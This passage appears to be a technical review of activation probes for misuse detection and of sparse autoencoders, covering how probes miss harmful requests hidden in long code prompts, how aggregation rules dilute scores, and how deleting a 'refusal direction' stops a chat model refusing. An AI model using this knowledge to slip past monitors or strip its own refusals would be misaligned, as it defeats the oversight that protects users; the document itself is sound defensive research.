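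These two failures are especially hard to notice. Both probes raised fewer false alarms on long harmless text than on short text, so a team that tracked only false alarms would have seen a slight improvement. Passing uncertain cases to a larger model would not catch the missed attacks either, if their scores look like those of ordinary harmless text. By contrast, the 20-head maximum probe flagged 82.14 percent of long harmless texts, which would have caused complaints within hours.

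On long text, most missed attacks seem to result from the aggregation rule rather than from changes in the activations that make them unreadable to the probe. The two linear probes in the table were trained the same way and differ only in the rule they use to combine scores when in use and the threshold that goes with it. Changing the rule cut missed attacks from 99.13 to 1.73 percent. Replacing attention weights with a maximum after training similarly cut missed attacks from 87.88 percent to zero. The scores near the harmful request were therefore still high, but averaging had diluted them. In both cases, false alarms on long text rose sharply, to 13.55 and 43.97 percent.

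Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling-window probe for further experiments. It has ten heads and a window of ten tokens, and it takes an attention-weighted average within each window. Its 1.23 percent false alarm rate means ten false alarms in 812 texts. The two long-text figures may make the probe look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose it after comparing designs on test data that included the long texts. Its advantage over the older designs is too large for that to matter much. The researchers also resampled their 100 training runs to see how far luck could explain the difference in overall test error. The rolling-window probe beat the mean probe every time and the attention-weighted probe more than 99.6 percent of the time.

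The 82.14 percent figure is not typical of maximum rules. The ten-head version flagged 7.76 percent, and results for several of these probes varied widely between training runs.

Monitors that read the text itself can also do worse on long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the same prompts, it missed 6.06 percent of the long attacks. The smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41 percent of them, compared with 11.37 percent of the attacks in short text.

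The test covers a fairly easy kind of long attack, in which someone hides a complete request in a large amount of unrelated code. All the evidence is in one place, which suits a rule that looks for a local peak. An attack spread over a long conversation might never produce such a peak, although a peak is still possible because each activation can carry information from earlier tokens.

### Training on long text

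Adding long texts to the training data also works. The attention-weighted probe trained this way missed 1.34 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.17 percent of long harmless texts, so the design can handle long texts when its training data includes them.

Training on long text cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training on short text. A million-token prompt produces a million activations at the layer the probe reads, and the full set of long examples does not fit in the training chips' memory, so they had to write a custom system to move data in and out. The rolling-window probe gets most of the benefit without this expense. Its overall test error, which also covers short prompts and several kinds of attack, was 2.64 percent, compared with 2.38 percent for the probe trained on long text.

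### Evidence from other models

There appears to be no direct replication on another model. In the nearest work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Reflection AI's model Beam-501B. Their training conversations were already long, with a median of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of about 221,000, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer avoids most of the shift from short text to long.

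They compared three main designs. The first scores each token separately and uses the highest score. The second applies the attention-weighted rule to all the tokens read so far. The third is recurrent and updates a 128-number summary at every token. With thresholds set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the three detected 92.7, 93.0 and 94.1 percent of harmful conversations, respectively. The attention-weighted rule therefore performs about as well as the others when training includes long conversations, which agrees with the Gemini result.

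The attention-weighted probe did worse at finding which part of a conversation was harmful. Alfano and colleagues measured this with a version of AUROC that counts only false alarm rates up to 10 percent, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.786, compared with 0.835 for the per-token probe and 0.884 for the recurrent probe. A likely reason is that an average over the whole conversation changes slowly, so it responds weakly to a new harmful step and stays high after the harm has ended.

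All the probes also got worse at detecting harmful passages as the preceding text grew longer, and so did the language models that Alfano and colleagues used as text classifiers. They caution that length may not be the only cause, because the passages also differed in content. Only 29 conversations had a passage with at least 128,000 tokens before it.

Their results on false alarms are more encouraging. They ran the probes on 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, several times longer than anything in training. The recurrent probe flagged 0.56 percent of the sessions, the per-token probe 0.65 percent and the attention-weighted probe 1.62 percent.

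The recurrent probe flagged far fewer long sessions than it would have if every token carried the same independent risk of triggering a flag. Under that assumption, a threshold that flags 5 percent of 19,000-token texts, about the median length in the validation set, would flag about 93 percent of million-token texts. The probe flagged 18 sessions in total, and even if all of them had been among the 339 longest, the rate in that group would be only about 5 percent. The harmless conversations used for validation were deliberately difficult, while ordinary coding work contains little that resembles a cyberattack. The risk per token depends heavily on what the text is about, so a calculation from length alone can badly overestimate how often long texts are flagged.

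He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied the same weakness of peak-seeking rules on text of ordinary length. They trained probes on Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma-2 models to detect requests about chemical and biological weapons in exchanges averaging about 3,000 tokens. Rules that relied mainly on the highest scores raised false alarms on harmless expert discussions, because a few technical terms were enough to raise the final score. Their alternative averages the scores within 16-token windows, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalizes uneven scores on harmless text. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, this method detected 35.55 percent more harmful exchanges, in relative terms, than strong existing probes.

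He and colleagues did not test a shift from short to long text, and their rule doesn't remove the length problem in principle. The windows overlap, so a single token with a very high score raises the averages of sixteen windows, and all eight selected windows may contain that token. Averaging over sixteen tokens makes one such token less likely to cause an alarm, but a longer text still has more chances to cause one.

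### What short validation texts could have revealed

In the Gemini experiment, the probes' results on short text barely predicted their results on long text. Three of the probes flagged nearly the same share of short harmless prompts: 1.05 percent for the mean, 1.01 percent for the moving average and 1.12 percent for the 20-head maximum. On long harmless text, the mean flagged 0.5 percent, the moving average 13.55 percent and the 20-head maximum 82.14 percent. The short prompts in this comparison were also coding requests, so a change of subject can't explain the difference.

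Validating a probe without a length shift can even lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Kramár and colleagues repeated their comparison on the open model Gemma-2 9B, using public datasets whose training and test texts came from the same source. The attention-weighted probe, which had missed most long attacks on Gemini, had a median AUROC of 0.983, and the rolling-window probe had 0.979. These scores would give a developer no reason to prefer the rolling-window design. Averaging over all tokens made the probes of Stacey and colleagues more robust to a change of task, but it fails when the text becomes very long.

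More short examples would not show whether a probe is reliable on long text. The Gemini validation set contained 8,283 short harmless prompts. If each had 1,000 tokens and a probe flagged none of them, its false alarm rate would be below about 0.036 percent per 1,000 tokens, with 95 percent confidence. Even if false alarms in different 1,000-token stretches were independent, the chance of at least one in a 900,000-token text could still be as high as 28 percent.

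Developers could have discovered dilution using only short texts, however. A developer who knows the rule and the typical score of a harmless token can calculate the effect of adding more harmless tokens, as in the fifty-token example. Another simple check is to sort the validation prompts by length, since the short attacks ranged up to 10,000 tokens and a mean probe should already miss more of the longer ones. The best check is to pad labelled short prompts with harmless text and run the probe again, which requires no new labels and no training on the padded texts.

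An automated search in the same study suggests that including long attacks in the validation set can help find probes that work on long text, even when they are trained only on short text. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. They started from an attention-weighted probe, trained every candidate on short text only, and included long attacks in the validation score. The search tried about 2,500 candidates and arrived at maximum-based rules on its own. Its final design, retrained on the same short data as the other probes, missed 4.76 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.72 percent of long harmless texts.

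## Sparse dictionaries and the assumption that every position is alike

In the Gemini experiment, many of the probes failed on long texts because of the rule that combined their token scores. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such rule. It takes one activation at a time, without its position in the text, and returns a list of latents. Position may still matter, because a token at position 5,000 follows far more text than a token at position 5, and its activation may have to hold more information about that text.

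### The training objective

An SAE computes one number per latent from the activation x, sets most of these numbers to zero, and adds up the directions of the latents that remain:

u = Wx + c

z = u with most entries set to zero

x̂ = Dz + b

Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and z holds the latents' strengths. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize a sum over the training activations:

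loss = Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser list.

The four common variants differ in which entries of u they keep:

| Variant | Entries of u that survive | Penalty R | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All positive entries | Sum of the latents' strengths | Varies |
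| JumpReLU | Entries above a learned threshold, one per latent | Number of active latents | Varies |
| TopK | The K largest | None | Always K |
| BatchTopK | The K × B largest in a batch of B activations | None | Varies, with an average of K |

For u = (5, 2, 0.4, −1), ReLU keeps the first three entries, JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the first two, and TopK with K = 1 keeps only the 5. If a second activation in the batch has u = (1.5, 0.3, −1, −2), BatchTopK with K = 1 keeps two entries in total, both from the first activation. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this ranking, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik explain in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

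Developers usually shuffle activations before training SAEs, which discards the order of the text. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled activations in groups of about a million for *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) also shuffled activations for *Llama Scope*, a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, because activations from the same document are highly correlated and would make the training data less varied.

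### Why a sum over positions is an assumption about text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) showed in *Priors in Time* that this loss implies a statistical assumption about language. They treat the latents as unknown causes of the activations, with each activation xₜ equal to Dzₜ plus Gaussian noise. The squared error is then, apart from constants, the negative log probability of the activations given the latents.

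By Bayes' rule, the probability of the latents given the activations is proportional to that probability times a prior, which is the probability of the latents before anyone has seen the activations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the most probable latents under a prior that satisfies

−log P(z₁, …, z_T) = λR(z₁) + … + λR(z_T) + constant

or equivalently

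P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

The prior is a product with one factor per position, so it treats the positions as independent. Every factor contains the same function R, so the distribution is also the same at every position. Together, these two assumptions are stronger than stationarity, because a stationary sequence can still have correlations between neighbours.

With λ = 0.1, the JumpReLU penalty multiplies the prior probability by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, for each additional active latent. This factor is the same at position 5 and position 5,000, whether or not the latent was active one token earlier.

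TopK and BatchTopK limit the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty. Lubana and colleagues write these limits as constraints that also add up over positions. This is an approximation for BatchTopK, because using more latents for one activation leaves fewer for the rest of the batch. The derivation replaces the shared limit with a fixed penalty per latent, which makes the positions independent again.

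The number of active latents depends only on z, so its prior distribution is also the same at every position. This is the constant-sparsity assumption, that the number of concepts in an activation does not systematically rise or fall along a text. TopK enforces it exactly, and BatchTopK fixes the average count during training. With ReLU and JumpReLU, it is only a prior, which the data can outweigh.

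A false prior doesn't necessarily make an SAE much worse. The derivation leaves out the encoder, whose input is an activation the model has already computed from the preceding text. An SAE that processes each position separately can therefore still find information about earlier positions.

### How activations change along a text

To test the assumptions, Lubana and colleagues recorded activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared these activations with a stationary surrogate, an artificial version whose statistics are the same at every position.

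They first estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of directions the activations occupy. They scaled all activations to length 1 and compared different texts at the same position t:

dimension at t = 1 / average of (x · x′)² over pairs of texts

If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the average is 1/k and the formula gives k. The dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant in the surrogate made by shuffling the positions within each text.

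Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts per activation, but the formula measures variety across texts. If every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn at random from 1,000 orthogonal ones, the formula would give 1,000. The rise could therefore occur because texts become more different from one another as they go on, even if the number of concepts per activation stays the same.

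The second measurement was the cosine similarity between a token's activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary sequence, this similarity depends only on the distance between the tokens. In the real activations, it also depended on position, which is direct evidence against stationarity.

They then measured how much of an activation's variance lies in the directions spanned by the activations before it. The activations from a 500-token context explained up to 80 percent. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so if the variance were spread evenly, 500 random directions would capture only about 22 percent. This result contradicts independence but not stationarity, because strong correlations could be the same at every position.

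### Nearby activations with different latents

Lubana and colleagues also analysed what happens when an SAE's budget, K, is too small for the data. An activation's support is the set of latents active for it, and its local dimension, m, is the number of independent directions in which it can change and still be an activation the model produces. If K is below m and the SAE still reconstructs the activations well, some nearby activations must have different supports. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching.

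The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every activation in some region had the same K active latents. Each reconstruction would be a weighted sum of the same K directions plus a constant, so the reconstructions would fill at most K dimensions. The activations fill m dimensions, so the SAE would miss all the variation in at least m − K of them, and its error would be high.

The paper's main statement includes the case K = m, but the proof does not cover that case, and the statement is not true there in general. For example, on a flat two-dimensional sheet, the same two latents can reproduce every point in a region. The result also matters only in regions large enough that the missed variation exceeds the error the SAE makes anyway.

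Support switching can happen even when reconstruction is nearly perfect. Suppose the activations lie in a plane, each activation can use only one latent, and the latents point in directions spaced every 10 degrees, starting at 0. An activation at 14 degrees gets the 10-degree latent, and one at 16 degrees gets the 20-degree latent. These two activations are almost the same but share no latents, while activations at 6 and 14 degrees are farther apart and share one. The reconstruction always captures at least 99 percent of the activation's squared length. Someone who saw only the latents might conclude that the model had switched from one concept to another between 14 and 16 degrees.

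Lubana and colleagues suggest that this helps explain feature splitting, in which several narrow latents divide up what looks like one broad concept. The theorem does not show how often K is below m in a real model.

### An activation with more concepts than the budget allows

Suppose a TopK SAE has a budget of 32 and receives an activation made of 48 orthogonal concepts, each with strength 1. Suppose also that its dictionary has exactly one latent for each concept. The activation's squared length is 48, and the best reconstruction leaves out 16 concepts, so the explained variance is at most

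32 / 48 ≈ 67 percent

The SAE still returns 32 active latents, as it does for every other activation. Anyone who checks the list for one of the 16 omitted concepts will wrongly conclude that the activation doesn't contain it.

Small random differences in strength decide which 32 latents are kept, so two activations that contain the same 48 concepts would share only about 21 latents on average (32 × 32/48).

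A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 0.5 would return all 48 latents and reconstruct the activation fully, and the user could see that the active count had risen. But the count is a reliable sign only if concepts keep their strength as more of them appear. If the activation's length stays fixed at 1, each concept's strength falls from 0.18 to 0.14 as the number of concepts rises from 32 to 48. With thresholds at 0.15, the active count would then fall from 32 to zero.

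Equal strengths are close to the worst case for TopK. If the 16 omitted concepts were only a quarter as strong as the others, the SAE would still miss them all but explain 97 percent of the variance. The dictionary could also learn latents for common combinations of concepts, which would improve the reconstruction but make each latent harder to interpret.

### How large is the effect?

Measurements on real SAEs suggest that longer text worsens reconstruction only modestly, at least up to about 8,000 tokens. Llama Scope trained TopK SAEs with K = 50 on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then replaced the ranking with a threshold so that the number of active features could vary. It then ran the SAEs on 166 documents, each cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12 percent higher than on the training data but had roughly levelled off, and the number of active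 features had risen from 50 to 55.

Both changes are in the direction Lubana and colleagues' argument implies, but an increase of five latents is far from the 48-concept example. The long documents also came from a different source than the training data, so new subject matter may account for some of the increase.

Lieberum and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring error at each position in text like their training data. The error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the pattern depended on which part of the model the SAE read. For attention outputs, the error was nearly flat after about 100 tokens. For feed-forward outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. For the residual stream, it kept rising but gradually levelled off. An average over all positions therefore overstates the error on the first few tokens and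 slightly understates it on most later ones.

Both collections date from 2024 and were tested on texts that are short by current standards. The long prompts in the Gemini experiment were about 110 times as long as Llama Scope's longest documents, and the error may not stay level at that length.

Many models place a special marker at the first position of every text, and both teams left its activations out of the training data. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model, they also left out the fixed opening of each prompt, partly because its activation vectors are much longer than the others.

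Ignoring earlier positions also adds little to the reconstruction error. Luo and colleagues added a correction to trained SAEs based on the latents active a fixed number of tokens earlier, with one fitted weight per latent. On the small model Pythia-160M, latents from the previous token removed 0.89 percent of a BatchTopK SAE's error, and latents from 32 tokens back removed 0.22 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, the previous token's latents removed about 0.40 percent. A correction that combined many positions or different latents might do better.

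### What the latents leave out

Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, its list of latents can be a poor guide to what information the model retains. Luo and colleagues measured how far activations point along a latent's direction after the latent fires. In ordinary documents, the excess over the usual level decayed roughly as (number of tokens)^(−0.32). In texts spliced together from unrelated sentences, the exponent was about −0.9. By these fits, 23 percent of the excess seen one token later remains after 100 tokens in an ordinary document, compared with 1.6 percent in a spliced one. The model's activations therefore carry information about the document over many tokens, but a standard SAE doesn't explicitly show which latents carry it.

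Lubana and colleagues found that SAE latents mostly follow the current word. They separated the activations for short stories into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how similar the latents were to each part. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, three kinds of SAE scored 0.54 on the fast part and between 0.35 and 0.37 on the slow part. When the researchers grouped tokens by their latents, the groups reflected shared words more than events in the story.

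In a more controlled experiment, researchers arranged nine unrelated words randomly in a grid and gave the model 500-token walks between neighbouring words as text. The model could learn the layout only from the walk. A simple two-dimensional projection of the model's activations showed the grid clearly, but the same projection of the SAE latents showed it only in part. A user who looked only at the latents would underestimate what the model had learned.

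Lubana and colleagues also tested sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. They cite earlier work showing that language models can resolve such sentences. Grouping the words by their SAE latents still suggested the misreading in which "old man" is a phrase. A user could therefore blame the model for a mistake it had not made. However, the comparison relies on similarity between latents and does not test how the model used the words.

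### Adding time to the dictionary

Researchers have proposed several SAEs that take the order of the text into account. The simplest change is the Temporal SAE, from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. It reserves 20 percent of the latents for high-level information and adds a term to the loss that encourages these latents to stay similar from one token to the next. For text i in a batch, the main part of this term is

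−log( e^(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ e^(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) )

Here zᵢ holds the high-level latents at one token, zᵢ′ holds those at the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The sum in the denominator runs over all the texts in the batch. Without this sum, training could satisfy the term by making the high-level latents identical everywhere.

The change barely reduced reconstruction quality. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75 percent of the variance, compared with 76 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. Simple classifiers trained on the Temporal SAE's latents were clearly better at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the new term with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, accuracy on these two tasks fell by 0.07 and 0.10 in Pythia-160M.

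It is less certain that the reserved latents reliably capture slow information. Bhalla and colleagues scored how sharply latents change between tokens, where lower scores mean smoother behaviour. In Pythia-160M, they reported 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the rest. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, the high-level group scored higher, at 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the rest. For Gemma-2-2B, both teams reported 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the rest.

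Temporal Feature Analysis, which Lubana and colleagues propose, departs further from the standard design. It splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer computes the predictable part of each activation from earlier activations, and a standard SAE then describes the remainder, which is the new information. The sparsity constraint applies only to this remainder, and so does the assumption of independence. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be false there too.

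In tests by Lubana and colleagues, the method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. The predictable part scored 0.75 on the slow component of the activations, roughly double the SAEs' score. It also showed the grid of words clearly and grouped the tokens of a story by event. But the predictable part isn't sparse, so a person can't read it as a short list of concepts. The method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. The researchers suggest that standard SAEs may suit late layers better than middle ones.

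The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues gives each latent its own memory. At each token, it computes a new sparse strength aⱼ for latent j and mixes it with the stored value hⱼ:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

In this formula, λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999 that sets how slowly the latent fades. A value of 0.9 halves the stored strength in about 7 tokens, and 0.99 halves it in about 69. The SAE reconstructs the activation from the stored values, so training raises λⱼ when slower fading improves the reconstruction. Most latents faded quickly, but a small group faded slowly and tracked the subject of the text.

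Luo and colleagues compared the methods using the same training budget and about 20 new latents per token. The table gives explained variance, first using everything each method stores and then using only the 20 largest entries.

| Method | Pythia-160M: all entries | Pythia-160M: 20 largest | Gemma-2-2B: all entries | Gemma-2-2B: 20 largest | Non-zero entries per token (Pythia, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
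| BatchTopK | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 19, 20 |
| Temporal SAE | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.702 | 0.681 | 19, 20 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.913 | 0.238 | 0.623 | 0.294 | 2,661, 3,678 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.725 | 0.689 | 476, 560 |

No method clearly reconstructs better than BatchTopK, which is consistent with earlier positions being able to remove only a little of the error. Temporal Feature Analysis did worse here than in its original tests, which used twice as much training data. The results are averaged over positions, so they don't show whether any method prevents error from rising along a text. All three methods keep a sparsity budget for new latents that does not depend on position.

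The benefit of a Persistent SAE is clearer in monitoring. Luo and colleagues tested it on records of AI agents that had read a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material such as an email. They fitted probes at the end of the untrusted text and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on standard SAE latents and fast latents detected the injection best at first but fell towards chance. Probes on slow latents kept a clearer signal at longer distances.

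The stored values alone may not explain this result. The slow latents that Luo and colleagues list as examples for Gemma-2-2B have λ between 0.77 and 0.92, so their stored values halve every 3 to 8 tokens and would be almost gone after 350. Unless other latents are much slower, the signal must come mainly from the same latents firing again because the model's own activations still contain the information. Luo and colleagues suggest that both the stored values and the repeated firing contribute.

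Slow latents are harder to explain in words than fast ones. In an automated test of how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, slow latents scored 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B and fast latents scored 0.89. The description covers only the new strength at each token, which may poorly reflect what a slow latent has stored.

Another option for long conversations is to give up detail about individual tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trains an SAE on the averages. Each turn then gets about 128 latents, whatever its length, so the constant-sparsity assumption now applies to turns instead of tokens.

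Der and colleagues' results also show why a user shouldn't put averaged activations into a standard SAE. On a scale where returning all zeros gives an error of 1, a standard SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages. The turn-averaged SAE reduced the error on averages to 0.097, but its error on single tokens was 1.799, worse than returning all zeros. An SAE trained on both kinds of input had errors of 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on single tokens.

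## Sparse dictionaries on material outside their training data

People run standard SAEs on text about an unfamiliar subject or in an unfamiliar language more often than they run them on turn averages. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, and training allocates them to whatever most reduces the error on one collection of text. Anyone who runs the SAE on other text relies on the coverage assumption, that the dictionary has a latent for each concept that matters in that text. Anyone who relies on the latents' labels also assumes that a description inferred from examples in one corpus fits the latent's behaviour in another.

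### What happens to a concept with no latent

Suppose a dictionary has a latent for human medicine, with direction m, but none for veterinary medicine. The model represents veterinary medicine along the direction

v = 0.6m + 0.8r

where r is at right angles to m and far from every other latent. A text about a sick horse adds 10v to the activation, which equals 6m + 8r. The encoder gives the human medicine latent a strength of 6, and the weak overlaps between r and the other latents fall below their thresholds. The reconstruction is 6m and the error is 8r. Measured by squared length, 36 percent of the concept goes to the wrong latent and 64 percent goes into the error.

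A text about a hospital patient that adds 6m to the activation produces the same list of latents. The squared error is 64 for the horse text and 0 for the patient text, but a user who reads only the list doesn't see this difference.

How much of a missing concept goes into the error depends on how close the concept is to existing latents. With 16,384 randomly placed latents in 2,304 dimensions, a random new direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with its nearest latent, so nearly all of it would go into the error. A concept closely related to familiar ones mostly activates their latents instead. Because the dictionary has more latents than the space has dimensions, some combination could usually reproduce the missing concept's direction exactly, but it would need far more latents than the sparsity constraint allows.

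Training does little to stop the wrong latents from firing on inputs unlike the training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that a ReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Training moves the boundary only in response to training activations, so the active side can include large regions that contained none. A latent that perfectly separates its concept from everything else in the training data may therefore still fire on a concept absent from that data.

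Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, found evidence that unfamiliar text activates more latents. They trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without misspellings, then trained ReLU SAEs on its activations. When they put a typo in every word of new stories, the number of different latents active over a story rose by nearly 30 percent. They left out TopK SAEs because those activate a fixed number of latents. The typos were new to the model as well as to the SAE, so the experiment can't show whether the rise came from a gap in the dictionary, a change in the model's own processing, or both.

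Other evidence suggests that the error contains concepts missing from the dictionary. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its length. Purely random errors would not be predictable. But an SAE whose reconstructions were always slightly too short would also leave a predictable error, so the result doesn't prove that concepts are missing.

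Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough. But according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in an SAE with 34 million latents.

### How the training corpus shapes the dictionary

An early study, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024), tested whether an SAE could express a chat model's "refusal direction" with a few latents. Earlier research had defined this direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Deleting it from the activations largely stops the model from refusing harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other using chat transcripts. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and identical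 settings.

The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The chat SAE's main latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The two latents that contributed most in the web-text SAE would not lead a user to think of refusal. One fired mainly at the end of the assistant's answers, and the other fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

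The standard quality measures showed a much smaller difference:

| SAE trained on | Explained variance on chats | Explained variance on web text | Active count on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 |
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 |

A user who saw 75 percent instead of 81 percent might expect slightly less precise results, but not the loss of a concept central to the model's safety. Kissane and colleagues used one small model and trained one SAE per corpus, so the exact ratio of latents may differ in other setups.

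Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in larger models. In *Feature Drift*, they trained SAEs on web text and base models, then ran them on the corresponding chat models. Switching to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percent, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. These losses are small, but different latents were active. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed noticeably, the two models' sets of active latents had an overlap of only 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means identical.

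For Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that responded most strongly to harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, once for the base model and once for the chat model. The two lists shared only 5 latents. The chat model's 64 latents could be combined into a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the refusal direction, and deleting this combined direction reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100 percent to about 10 percent. The old dictionary therefore contained the content, but spread thinly over latents that had mostly been inactive on the same prompts in the base model. Someone labelling those latents from the base model's activations would have had little reason to mention harmful requests.

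One remedy is to train an SAE on the kind of text it will be used for. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, and less of their remaining error was linearly predictable, which fits the idea that the general SAEs lacked medical concepts. However, they put all the training text into a uniform format, which may explain some of the gain.

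*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive approach that keeps the original SAE. A second SAE learns to predict the first one's reconstruction error on text from the new domain, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The original latents keep their meaning, and the new ones capture what the original SAE missed.

A specialised corpus can also make a dictionary less reliable. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that SAEs with different random starting weights learn less similar sets of latents when their training text goes beyond the model's own training data. The overlap is often low even on ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their latents between runs that differed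 only in their random starting weights. Whether a particular concept gets its own latent may therefore depend partly on chance.

The usable dictionary can also be much smaller than its stated size, because some latents never fire. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used identical settings on several models and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause is a large constant offset in the activations. If γ is the length of the average activation divided by the typical spread around it, the share of latents that ReLU keeps permanently at zero before training is approximately

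Φ(−4.26/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 4.26 is the value for 100,000 test activations. The share of dead latents is negligible at γ = 1 and about 39 percent at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. Competition between latents in a TopK SAE leaves many more dead. First subtracting the average activation reduced dead latents at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98 percent to under 5 percent. Simon and colleagues could avoid dead latents on every language model they tried, so this problem mainly affects SAEs for images and biology.

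### Choosing a latent on one dataset and using it on another

Even if a dictionary contains a suitable latent, a user still has to find it. Users usually pick the latent that best separates the two classes in a labelled dataset, which amounts to a probe that reads a single latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question.

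They used Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents and chose latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, some of which the passage doesn't answer. On new SQuAD questions, the best latents in layer 31 were about 80 percent accurate and a linear probe on the full activation about 90 percent. Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other datasets:

- **Similar reading questions:** a few of the chosen latents matched the linear probe.
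- **Yes/no questions about a passage:** the latents did poorly.
- **Equations, some with an undefined variable:** several latents and the linear probe did well.
- **Questions about the age of a named person, who may or may not be famous:** a few latents did fairly well and the linear probe did badly.

Performance on SQuAD would not have predicted this pattern. Results also depended on the layer. In layer 20, all but one of the latents chosen using SQuAD were no better than guessing on the celebrity questions. When the researchers searched that layer using the other datasets, they found different latents that were good for celebrities, equations and yes/no questions. A user who started with SQuAD might have wrongly concluded that the dictionary contained nothing relevant.

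Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it did no better than the best single latent. The latents found with SQuAD may each represent a narrower concept, such as a missing name in a passage, that coincides with answerability in that dataset. This would be another failure of the single-concept assumption. The study covers one concept in one family of models, and it used a simple search method because that is what practitioners commonly use.

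SAE latents don't clearly transfer better or worse than probes on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression under several difficult conditions, including shifted data.

### Labels that fit only one corpus

A latent's description can reflect only the texts in the corpus used to write it. *FADE* (2025) reports a latent that fired on line breaks, but preprocessing had removed all line breaks from that corpus. *FADE* identifies such gaps as a main cause of poor descriptions in its tests.

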